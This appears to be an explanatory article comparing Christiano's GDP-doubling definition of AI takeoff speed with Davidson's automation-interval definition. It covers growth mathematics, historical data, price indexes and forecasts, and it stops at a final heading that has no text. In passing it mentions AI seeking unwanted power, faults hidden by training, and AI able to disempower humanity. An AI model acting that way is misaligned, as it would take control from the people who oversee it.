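# Two definitions of AI takeoff speed: GDP doublings and the automation interval

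## What are the two definitions of AI takeoff speed?

In discussions of AI risk, "takeoff" means AI going from "being a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one", as the research group AI Impacts puts it in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). Takeoff speed is how fast this happens, which is a separate question from when it happens. Two people who agree on the decade in which very powerful AI will arrive can still disagree about whether the years just before it will look ordinary or already very strange.

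Two definitions make AI takeoff speed measurable. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), proposed the first in a February 2018 blog post. It compares how quickly world output doubles at different times. Tom Davidson proposed the second in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It is the number of years between AI that could take over a modest share of the world's mental work and AI that could take over all of it.

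Earlier, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had measured takeoff speed by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, he called takeoff fast if this took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Christiano and Davidson both look at a period before AI matches people at everything. Davidson does so because he thinks the bigger disagreement about speed is over the time between AI that is below human level but already has huge effects and human-level AI.

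### Why the speed matters

Takeoff speed matters in practice mostly because of what people could do with extra time. Davidson's first point in the full *Takeoff speeds report* is that a slower takeoff leaves more time between the first clear evidence of danger (say, an AI system plainly seeking power its developers did not want it to have) and the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. More people would also be paying attention by then.

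A slow takeoff also helps safety research. Before anyone builds AI that could cause a catastrophe, someone will probably build AI that has a similar structure and behaviour but is too weak to cause one. Alignment work on those weaker systems is likely to be especially useful because its results have a better chance of carrying over to the dangerous ones, and a fast takeoff leaves less time for it. However, it is uncertain how much the extra years would help. If developers respond to each visible fault by training until it stops showing, the faults that remain may be hidden ones, and a long takeoff could then pass with few clear warnings.

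Takeoff speed also affects how widely power is spread. A slow takeoff gives other companies and countries time to catch up with the leader, while a fast one raises the chance that a single actor gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. A slow takeoff also gives weaker AI time to change the world before the strongest systems arrive, for instance by shifting the balance between attack and defence in computer security. Detailed plans made today would then become outdated, which is an argument for building up general influence and resources instead.

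Davidson notes that, if the difficulty of building human-level AI is fixed, it arrives *later* in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, contrary to the usual association of "fast" with "soon". This is because the weaker systems that precede it do little to speed up AI research in a fast takeoff, while in a slow takeoff they have been helping for years.

### Christiano's doubling test

Under Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output here is gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. If it doesn't, takeoff is fast. Christiano added that the same order should hold at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling and so on.

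Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by recent standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while the world economy has recently grown by around 3% a year.

Christiano chose output because he regards it as a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantage. He thought both sides mostly agreed that very powerful AI would have enormous effects, but disagreed about what would happen before it arrived. He expected weaker AI to have radically changed the world by then, so anyone planning for the most powerful systems should imagine using those plans while "everything is already going crazy". The people he was arguing with pictured something closer to the world of 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The doubling test distinguishes these two views because, if weaker AI has already transformed the economy,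 output should grow very fast before it grows explosively.

Christiano's core argument for expecting a slow takeoff has two premises. A cruder version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, so somebody will build it first. And a cruder version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect as the finished version. AI able to push growth to, say, 50% a year should therefore come before AI able to push it to 100%, and he guessed that the gap would be years. He thought this pattern fitted the history of technology well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

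The first premise is hard to deny. The argument depends mostly on the second, and the best-known objection to it compares humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans and have broadly similar brains, yet they have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. If the cruder AI is to its successor as chimpanzees are to humans, it will be of little use, and growth will jump when the successor arrives.

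Christiano called this the best argument on the other side but still thought it weak. He replied that evolution did not select for usefulness in the sense that matters here. The ability of human groups to outcompete chimpanzee groups was almost an accidental by-product of traits that natural selection favoured in individuals. Selection also acts on immediate advantages, so it never tuned chimpanzees for anything like scientific research, even if that would have helped them eventually. A quantity that nobody is optimising can change abruptly. AI developers, however, will optimise for usefulness at every stage, so an AI at the "chimpanzee" stage would be nothing like a chimpanzee and would do a great deal of valuable work.

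Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, answered this in 2021. He argued from the evolutionary record that a fairly small number of genetic changes to an animal adapted to chimpanzee life produced a creature that could eventually build nuclear power plants. He inferred that some small changes in a mind's design bring large jumps in generality, and that developers aiming at usefulness may come across such a change, as evolution did. He also doubted that weaker AI, however useful, would get past regulation and institutional reluctance fast enough to double the economy.

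This evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. Christiano gives a good reason why the human case might not repeat, but that isn't a reason to think AI's usefulness will rise smoothly. Yudkowsky's example shows that jumps are possible, though it is a single case and involves a very different process. They could agree on the test. Yudkowsky disliked how Christiano framed the debate, but he was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, as long as an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling.

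### Davidson's automation interval

Davidson defines takeoff speed as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate 100% of them. Most of the terms in this definition have technical meanings.

A *cognitive task* is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a plumber, for whom making sense of the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding what to do from one second to the next are all cognitive tasks, and only the physical execution is not.

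The *weighting* settles how much each task counts. A task's weight is its share of everything people earned in 2020:

weight of task T = (total pay people earned while doing T) ÷ (total pay people earned)

Each person's pay for T is the time they spent on it multiplied by their hourly wage. So "20% of cognitive tasks" means a set of tasks that together accounted for a fifth of pay in 2020, not a fifth of the number of tasks. Fixing the weights at 2020 keeps the measure constant as the economy changes, but it ignores work that people invent later.

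Measuring automation against a fixed set of tasks can also make a milestone less dramatic than it sounds. In a companion forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson observes that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that come nowhere near automating the rest. AI could conceivably pass the 20% milestone in the same undramatic way.

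*Readily* limits how much help the AI may need. The engineering and changes to working practices must be profitable, and organisations must be able to finish them within a year if they make it a priority. An AI that could handle a firm's accounts only after the firm spent three years reorganising its records could not readily do the job.

To *automate* a task, AI also needs enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. Suppose someone trains an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks, but the world has only enough chips to run one copy. That AI can readily *perform* 50% of tasks but cannot readily *automate* them, because one copy cannot do all that work. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI could automate email only if it could write more emails a day than all the world's people do, and equally useful ones. The amount of AI needed to automate a task can also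 rise as other tasks are automated. If people freed from email spend their time programming, it takes more AI to replace all the programmers.

The definition leaves out the cost of running the AI. Davidson roughly calculated that hardware with the computing power of a human brain already rented for about $10 an hour. Prices were falling, so he expected AI that can do a task to do it more cheaply than a person. He allows that heavy demand for chips could push prices back up, or that the first AI able to do some valuable task might be very expensive to run. In the second case, he thinks it would make more sense to track when automation becomes profitable.

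Davidson calls his 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to pay for labour, so AI that took over a fifth of that work could add something like $10 trillion a year. At the end point, AI could replace all human mental labour, and Davidson believes it could by then very probably disempower humanity permanently if it aimed to.

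### What AI can do and what it does

Davidson's interval depends on what work AI could take over, even if a government banned AI from every workplace. It therefore measures *capabilities takeoff*, how fast AI's abilities grow, while Christiano's test measures *impact takeoff*, how fast AI's actual effects on the world grow.

Either capabilities takeoff or impact takeoff could be the faster one. AI capabilities might rise quickly while regulation and safety concerns limit their use. If those barriers fell over several decades, capabilities takeoff would be fast and impact takeoff slow. Alternatively, the barriers might keep AI's economic effect near zero until a system with its own goals forcibly pushed humans aside. The impact would then come almost all at once, after years of growing capabilities. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson weakly expects impact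 takeoff to be slower than capabilities takeoff if people succeed in aligning human-level AI, and faster if they fail.

He puts capability first even though he thinks impact is probably the more important question. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that this is partly because impact is harder to forecast. Forecasters have to predict what AI will be able to do, then guess how much regulation, shortages of physical equipment and the tedious work of fitting AI into existing businesses will hold it back. Those guesses may differ between fields. For example, an equipment shortage could slow technological progress in general but still leave whoever controls the AI with a huge military advantage.

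He also worries that output can be a poor guide to capability even when the figures are accurate. It can lag, so that the economic signs of dangerous AI appear only after the dangerous AI exists. It can also grow much less than capability does. Building a house takes materials and machinery that thinking can't replace, so if the number of human-level AIs went from 100 billion to a trillion, output might rise by much less than a factor of two.

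Davidson also reports output measures, such as the time it takes annual growth to go from 5% to 20%. Output correlates with military power, technological progress and the world's total productive capacity, and statisticians already measure it. Nobody has a straightforward way to measure the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, and he admits that capability measures run some risk of being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model". This is a real drawback, because two well-informed people could disagree about whether AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and no official series would settle it.

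The definitions also give different kinds of answers. Christiano's classifies a takeoff as slow or fast according to whether the four-year doubling comes first. Davidson's gives the length of an interval, without a cutoff between slow and fast. He says in general terms that a takeoff of a month would be fast and one of 50 years slow, but someone would still have to choose a cutoff to classify one of three years.

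| | Doubling test | Automation interval |
|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | Actual world output | What AI could readily automate, used or not |
| Form of the answer | Yes or no | A number of years |
| What it covers | The whole economy | Cognitive tasks only, weighted by 2020 pay |

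## What does the GDP-doubling test count as slow or fast?

In Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow only if the four-year doubling of world output ends before the one-year doubling starts. Without that condition, every takeoff would count as slow, because the one-year doubling would always fall inside a four-year doubling that began earlier. Suppose output doubles during 2040. Unless it shrank over the previous three years, it also at least doubles between the start of 2037 and the end of 2040. Under Christiano's wording, that doesn't count, because the four-year doubling has to be complete by the end of 2039.

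The GDP-doubling test classifies a takeoff as slow or fast by how abruptly growth accelerates. The date of the one-year doubling and the growth rate eventually reached don't affect the result.

### A formula for acceleration

The simplest way to describe an economy that speeds up as it gets bigger is to make its growth rate proportional to output raised to some power B. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a version of this formula to 12,000 years of history, as Roodman (2020) explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*:

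growth rate = a × (output)^B

Here a is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B is how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes, so every doubling takes equally long. If B is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Now compare one doubling with the next. At each point in the second doubling, output is twice what it was at the matching point in the first, so the growth rate is 2^B times as high. The economy therefore gets through the second doubling 2^B times as quickly:

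length of the next doubling = length of this doubling ÷ 2^B

If a doubling takes exactly a year, the one before it took 2^B years. Under this formula, growth always speeds up when B is above 0, so of the four-year stretches before the one-year doubling, the last has the most growth. Output doubles in that stretch if 2^B is at most 4, so the economy passes the test exactly when B is at most 2.

If an economy's successive doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, each is half as long as the one before, so B is 1. Starting at $100 trillion, the economy reaches $200 trillion after eight years, $400 trillion after four more and $800 trillion after another two, and then starts its one-year doubling. The four-year doubling ended two years before the one-year doubling began, so this takeoff counts as slow.

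If successive doublings take 25, 5 and 1 years, each takes a fifth as long as the one before, and B is about 2.3. Output grows by about 86% in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, just short of a doubling, so this takeoff counts as fast.

Growth of 86% in four years is about 17% a year, more than five times the current pace, so even a takeoff that narrowly fails the test follows a period of unusually fast growth. Takeoffs differ more in how large the economy becomes before the one-year doubling begins. With successive doublings that take 25, 5 and 1 years, output is only four times its starting level when the one-year doubling begins. If the economy started with the same 25-year doubling but B were 1, output would grow 25-fold by that point.

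The formula can't hold forever. When B is above 0, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. For example, doublings that take 8 years, 4 years, 2 years, 1 year and so on take 16 years in total. Roodman's fitted version reaches infinite output in about 2047, which he calls an impossible future. The formula is still a reasonable way to think about a few doublings in a row.

### Doubling-time ratios

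Real growth won't follow a single value of B, so Davidson looks at the *doubling-time ratio*, the length of one doubling divided by the length of the next. Under the formula, this ratio is 2^B. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. The lower figure comes from Christiano, whose best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2. Ratios between 2 and 4 pass Christiano's test, but Davidson gives them no label.

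The ratio can change during a takeoff. In Davidson's illustration, successive GDP doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, which gives ratios of 3, 4 and 2. His best guess in 2023 was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition, followed by ratios slightly below 2. He gave a more than 20% chance to a ratio above 8, and thought it plausible that every ratio would stay below 2.

This is why it matters that Christiano also wanted an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Suppose the economy jumps from doubling every 24 years to doubling every three, grows at that rate for three years and then starts doubling every year. The four-year condition holds, because output doubled in the three years before the one-year doubling, but the eight-year condition fails. Anyone who checked only the four-year condition would call this takeoff slow and miss its sharpest acceleration, the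 jump from 24 years to three.

### The historical record

A fast takeoff would have almost no precedent. AI Impacts searched for cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many. The output estimates came from Wikipedia, which took most of them from the economist Brad DeLong. The search turned up two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC:

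- Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, it doubled in 6,000 years, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000.

The industrial revolution is not on the list. By this standard it was slow.

The growth after 1300 also nearly made the list. Output doubled in the next 300 years but had not doubled in the previous 1,200. This case is excluded only because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth may have been recovery. The test counts an earlier doubling even if a slump has since undone some of it.

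The two exceptions rest on very weak data. For the older one, AI Impacts had to extrapolate from a 15,000-year period in which output grew by $0.6 billion, a third of the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling. Roodman estimates output in 10,000 BC by multiplying 4 million people by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. He also quotes McEvedy and Jones, whose historical population figures are widely used, jokingly admitting that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

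Christiano meant his threshold to describe a change more abrupt than any in the record. In 2021, after another researcher pointed out the exceptions, he conceded that a fast takeoff might resemble the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. But he doubted the numbers and expected later revisions to make those early accelerations look less abrupt.

The data for recent centuries are better. Davidson calculated these ratios from Roodman's series:

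| Year | Years output had taken to double | Average yearly growth this implies | Doubling-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 539 | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 1820 | 223 | 0.3% | 2.4 |
| 1870 | 83 | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| 1913 | 33 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 1940 | 31 | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 1962 | 26 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 23 | 3.1% | 0.7 |
| 2019 | 19 | 3.7% | 1.2 |

From 1100 to 1913 the ratios were between 2 and 3, and since then they have all been below 2. The early ratios are rough, because Roodman's data points are far apart and some of the doublings overlap (the 83-year doubling that ends in 1870 starts well before 1820), but none is close to 4. For the whole period since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5.

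A single value of B leaves out a lot of unevenness, though. For each date he tested, Roodman fitted his model to the earlier data and simulated what should have come next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. Acceleration seems to have come in bursts, so a long-run average is weak evidence about how abrupt the next burst would be.

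### World growth now

World output is not yet accelerating towards either threshold. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 3.1% for the year, down from 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Output doubles in about 23 years at 3.1% annual growth and in about 20 years at 3.5%. The IMF expects growth of 3.4% in 2027, according to Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026). The IMF thinks the AI boom is already offsetting the damage from much higher oil and gas prices, partly because of heavy investment in AI infrastructure.

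The fastest doubling in Davidson's table, which ended in 1977, required growth of about 4.7% a year, while a four-year doubling would require 19%. He treats 5% growth as a sign of something very unusual, as long as it comes from new technology and isn't a rebound from a war or disaster. The five-year average last exceeded 5% in 1974.

### Forecasts

In 2021, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30% and gave 10–20% to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. He later raised the 30% to 40–50%, but almost all of the new figure was for worlds close to the boundary, like the one above where output grows by 86% in four years instead of 100%. His probability for the most abrupt scenarios had fallen below 10%.

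Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also lean slightly towards slow. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) uses Christiano's exact wording. Its community forecast was 57% for slow in April 2025, from 221 forecasters, and was still 57% that October. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) had a 61% forecast for the eight-year doubling coming first in September 2025, from only 45 people.

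The 57% makes more sense as the chance that takeoff will be slow *if* it happens than as the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050. On Metaculus, WilliamKiely (2020) asked in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* about any four-year doubling before 2050, and in October 2025 the forecast was 43%. Any slow takeoff includes a four-year doubling, so if the two groups of forecasters agree, the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 can't be more than 43%.

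### How price indexes affect the result

The GDP-doubling test assumes that statisticians can tell when output has doubled. They need prices to add up apples and computers, and the answer can depend heavily on which year's prices they use. Wentworth (2021) gives a simple example in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* An economy produces three units of apples and three of brass, all priced at $1 per unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass production rises to 15 units, while the price and production of apples stay the same.

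At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. If this happened in one year, output would double within the year by the first calculation but not by the second.

Official figures for long periods have often used recent prices, which give little weight to whatever has become cheap. Wentworth notes that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of perhaps a trillion since 1960, while measured US output has grown about sixfold. He concludes that output could look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because the figures would mostly measure the things AI had not made cheaper. Smooth output growth in the past is therefore also weaker evidence that technology progressed smoothly.

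A similar thing happens when statisticians adjust spending for the price of a fixed basket of goods. Suppose AI makes half of a $100 basket ten times cheaper and the other half 10% cheaper. The basket then costs $50. If the first half instead becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs about $45, and measured output for the same total spending is only 11% higher than in the first case.

Many rich countries now reduce this problem by using "chained" figures. Statisticians measure growth from each year to the next with up-to-date prices, then multiply the yearly growth factors together. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which switched to chaining in 1996, calculates each year's growth once with the earlier year's prices and once with the later year's, then averages the two results. For the apples and brass, this method gives a growth factor of about 2.02, just enough for a doubling.

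Wentworth thinks chaining leaves his conclusion about long-run growth mostly intact, because a good still loses weight in GDP as its price falls. This affects the doubling test less than a 60-year comparison, since a boom has to show up in the figures for only one year or four years. But the boom will show up strongly only if people were already spending a lot on the goods that AI makes cheap. Entirely new goods have no earlier price, so nobody can say what a smartphone would have cost in 1960.

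Christiano thinks it fairly likely that takeoff will be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending mainly on how much value each measure assigns to AI research compared with other mental work.

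## How long would it take to go from 20% to 100% automation?

In 2023, Davidson estimated the automation interval at about three years, though he thought it could be a few months or two decades. He calculated it by dividing how much AI has to improve between the 20% and 100% milestones by how fast it will be improving at the time.

Davidson measured AI progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers can get the same result with half as many calculations, effective compute doubles even if the hardware stays the same. The *effective FLOP gap* (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, and he considered anything from about 10 to 100 million plausible.

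The method assumes that, with enough computing power, the algorithms of 2020 could have produced AI able to do every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess was that this would have taken 10^36 operations, about 300 billion times as many as the largest training run up to then.

### How big is the gap?

Some of Davidson's evidence comes from language models. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. After comparing what the two could do, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which would require about 90,000 times as much computing power. He also looked at how scores on language tests rise as models grow, and found that some tests would probably take 10,000 times as much training to master as others. The tasks in an economy vary more than language tests do.

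Comparisons of brain size suggest a much smaller gap. Among humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. If that held for a brain ten times larger, the difference would be about 120 points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to get from 20% to 100%. A model ten times larger needs roughly 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be about 100. Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a gap of about 10, because humans have about three times as many synapses and a model three times larger needs about ten times the compute.

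However, these comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale. AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it might automate a fifth of the world's mental work long before it could do the rest.

The gap could also be large because some work takes a long time to practise. Suppose AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from attempts that last ten seconds each, but the hardest tasks require attempts that last a month. That difference alone would multiply the training compute by more than 100,000. On the other hand, the gap could be small because the tasks within a job often depend on each other so closely that it is hard to hand over only some of them. AI might have to be almost good enough to do a whole job before it could take over a fifth of it with less than a year of reorganisation.

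In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report objected to how he combined this evidence. The reviewer argued that the brain comparisons give only a minimum for the gap, because they leave out AI's uneven abilities. Davidson seemed to be averaging several minimums, when it would make more sense to take the highest. The language tests would then put the gap at 10,000 or more. The gap could exceed 100 million if the hardest tasks also need reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which can take far more compute.

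Davidson doubts that the gap is much above 100,000 because a larger gap would fit badly with the link between brain size and IQ. But the reviewer thinks this evidence gives only a loose minimum for the gap, so it can't do much to rule out a larger one. The reviewer seems right, which is a reason to expect a slower takeoff than Davidson's best guess if the rest of his model holds.

### From eight years to three

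The speed depends on how quickly the effective compute in the largest training run grows:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson first estimated how fast this growth would be if AI did not contribute to it. He assumed that investment would speed up once companies and governments realised what AI was worth. The efficiency of algorithms would then double about every 2.2 years, while computing power per dollar and world spending on AI chips would each double about every three years. Each year, developers would also triple the share of the world's chips that they used for their largest training run, until that share reached a limit.

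Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 5 a year at first and about 2.5 a year once the share of chips stops rising. The average is about 3.2 a year, or half a power of ten. A gap of 10,000 is four powers of ten, so:

automation interval = 4 ÷ 0.5 = **8 years**

Crossing a gap of only 100 would take two or three years, because developers could cover half of it just by using a larger share of existing chips.

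The Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's simulation of the economy and AI research, adds delays and bottlenecks that lengthen the interval to about 12 years. But AI also does some of the research in the model, which cuts the interval to **5 years**.

AI's help matters this much because it grows as more tasks are automated. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, the people who were doing them can move to the other half, so research goes about twice as fast. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies the speed by at least 1/(1 − x). The gain can be larger because AI can do far more of the automated work than people did, but the tasks left to people still limit the speed of research. On Davidson's best guess, automating half the tasks could multiply the speed by at most eight.

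The notes Open Philanthropy published with the report include a simple version of this calculation. Suppose people working without AI would automate another 10% of all tasks each year, so that going from 20% to 100% would take eight years. Now suppose AI multiplies that pace by 1/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of tasks already automated. Progress is then 25% faster at the start, twice as fast when half of tasks are automated, and ten times as fast at 90%. The whole interval takes 3.2 years, which is 2.5 times faster than without AI. The full simulation gives about the same speed-up.

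Davidson was unsure of nearly every input, so he did a Monte Carlo analysis, running the model 10,000 times with values drawn at random from ranges he thought reasonable. He threw out draws that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. The remaining runs had a median gap of about 2,000 instead of 10,000, which shortened the interval to about four years. Many of these runs also made AI research easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up its own development by the time it reached 20% of the economy. That brought the median interval down to **2.9 years**.

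The difficulty of full automation matters more than any other input. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from 10^36 operations to about 10^31, the median interval fell to 1.7 years. If full automation requires less training, there is less room for a large gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation. Developers will also be using a smaller share of the world's chips when they reach 20%, so they can scale up faster.

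These are his 2023 results, in years:

| Estimate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Monte Carlo, AI research tasks only | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Monte Carlo, whole economy, lower training requirements | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own view, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own view, AI research tasks only | 1 | 5 | 25 |

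To reach his own estimates, Davidson adjusted the simulation results for things the model leaves out. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% to allow for gathering data, putting AI to work in research and moving people to new jobs. The two changes roughly cancel out at the median but make the range much wider.

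### How much depends on the definition?

The 20% starting point, which Davidson calls fairly arbitrary, has a large effect on the answer. The simple calculation that gives 3.2 years would give only 1.25 years starting from 50% and about 4.5 years starting from 5%, even though the course of automation is the same in all three cases.

The median interval is 2.9 years for the whole economy and 4.3 years for AI research alone. Davidson's explanation is that AI research, being easier to automate, reaches 20% automation earlier, when AI is still doing little to speed up progress. By the time AI can readily automate 20% of the whole economy, it may already have automated most of AI research, so the rest of the economy follows quickly.

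The 2020 task weights are harder to assess because a task's share of total pay tends to shrink once machines do it cheaply. Weights from 2020 therefore give little importance to work that computers had already taken over. Machine translation, the reviewer's example, may have a low value today because it has become cheap and reliable. The reviewer suggested repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 to see whether the results change.

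Fixed weights also leave out new kinds of work. Estimates of what full automation requires could include new tasks, but a slower takeoff leaves more time for new tasks to appear, so the distance would then depend partly on the speed.

### Problems with the model

The reviewer's objection to the size of the gap implies a slower takeoff, but the reviewer expected a faster one overall. The model treats better algorithms as a steady gain in efficiency. The reviewer thought a new trick might instead give AI abilities that extra computing power alone wouldn't. An example is "chain of thought", in which an AI works through a problem in steps before it answers.

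Better algorithms may also help more at larger scales. The reviewer cited experiments in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gained a larger advantage over an older design called the LSTM as computing power increased. If that pattern continued from 10^24 to 10^36 operations, a model like Davidson's would understate the gain from this one change by a factor of about 150.

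Another problem is that the Full Takeoff Model derives the difficulty of the easiest tasks from the size of the gap. If someone raises the difficulty of full automation to 1,000 times Davidson's assumption but leaves the difficulty of 20% automation unchanged, the model moves the 6% milestone, at which investment speeds up, about two and a half years earlier. Learning that the hardest work is harder than expected is no reason to think that AI will do the easiest work sooner, although the method has some logic, since if the hard tasks vary widely in difficulty, the easy ones may too.

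Davidson concedes that the model leaves out data, which could slow takeoff if good training data is hard to get. This weakens his broader conclusion in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard to achieve. He could rarely get a longer takeoff from the model with a training requirement below 10^38 operations, but a shortage of data could cause one even if the computing power needed were modest.

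The reviewer also complained that nobody had tested the model against the past. Progress since then offers a partial test of its inputs. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson and his colleagues expected. The Full Takeoff Model predicted full automation around 2040 with his original inputs, but updated inputs give a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The dates he gave in 2023 therefore look too late, but this doesn't show whether the interval was too long.

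### Has AI passed the 20% point?

Davidson thought AI in early 2023 couldn't readily automate even 1% of cognitive tasks, because its economic effect was small. He calculated that automating 1% of tasks would add about $500 billion a year to output, and automating 20% would add about $10 trillion.

AI companies' revenue is still far below Davidson's $10 trillion. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project put the leading companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing roughly fourfold annually. At that pace it would reach about $80 billion by the end of 2026, less than 1% of Davidson's figure. But customers usually pay less for AI than they gain from it, and revenue doesn't measure what AI could do in firms that haven't adopted it, how long those firms would need to reorganise, or whether there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the work.

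AI may have automated well over 20% of AI research. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, assumes that AI had automated 25–50% of AI research by January 2026. This would make research 1.33 to 2 times as fast. In 2023, Davidson expected AI to have automated roughly 20–40% of AI research by the time it could readily automate 20% of the whole economy. If both are right, AI could readily automate close to 20% of the economy at the start of 2026. But METR's range is an educated guess, and AI research could be further ahead of other work than Davidson expected.

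Even if AI has passed 20% automation in AI research, it is harder to argue that it has done so across all cognitive tasks, because Davidson also counts the mental side of manual work, which METR's range doesn't cover.

### The milestones newer models use

Newer models use milestones within AI development, which avoids having to measure a share of all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts with the *automated coder*, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The next milestone is an AI that matches the best human researchers at research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The last main milestone is superintelligence, which the group defines as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

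In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that going from an automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. The model gave 26% and 43% with his inputs. He raised both figures partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

The speed of this step depends heavily on whether AI's improvements in research taste are enough on their own to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. They were enough in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

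Lifland's odds aren't directly comparable with Davidson's three years, because superintelligence comes after 100% automation. Davidson guessed separately that going from AI that can do every cognitive task to superintelligence would take less than a year.

The AI Futures Project now expects the automated coder sooner than it did in 2025. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Later in 2026, the group said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

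METR's model is simpler, with 8 inputs instead of 33, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. The model never reaches 100%, because METR deliberately assumed that some work always remains for people. Getting from 25–50% in January 2026 to 99% in 2032 would take more than six years. That is longer than Davidson's 4.3-year median for AI research, even though METR's interval starts at a higher percentage and ends at a slightly lower one.

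The difference comes from how much more effective compute each model requires. METR assumes that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, compared with 3.2-fold in Davidson's calculation, which leaves out AI's help. But METR's formula for automation implies that going from 20% to 99% of AI research takes at least 8,000 times more effective compute, and tens of millions of times more with mid-range inputs. Davidson's best guess for the whole economy was 10,000 times more.

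## When does the choice of definition change the verdict?

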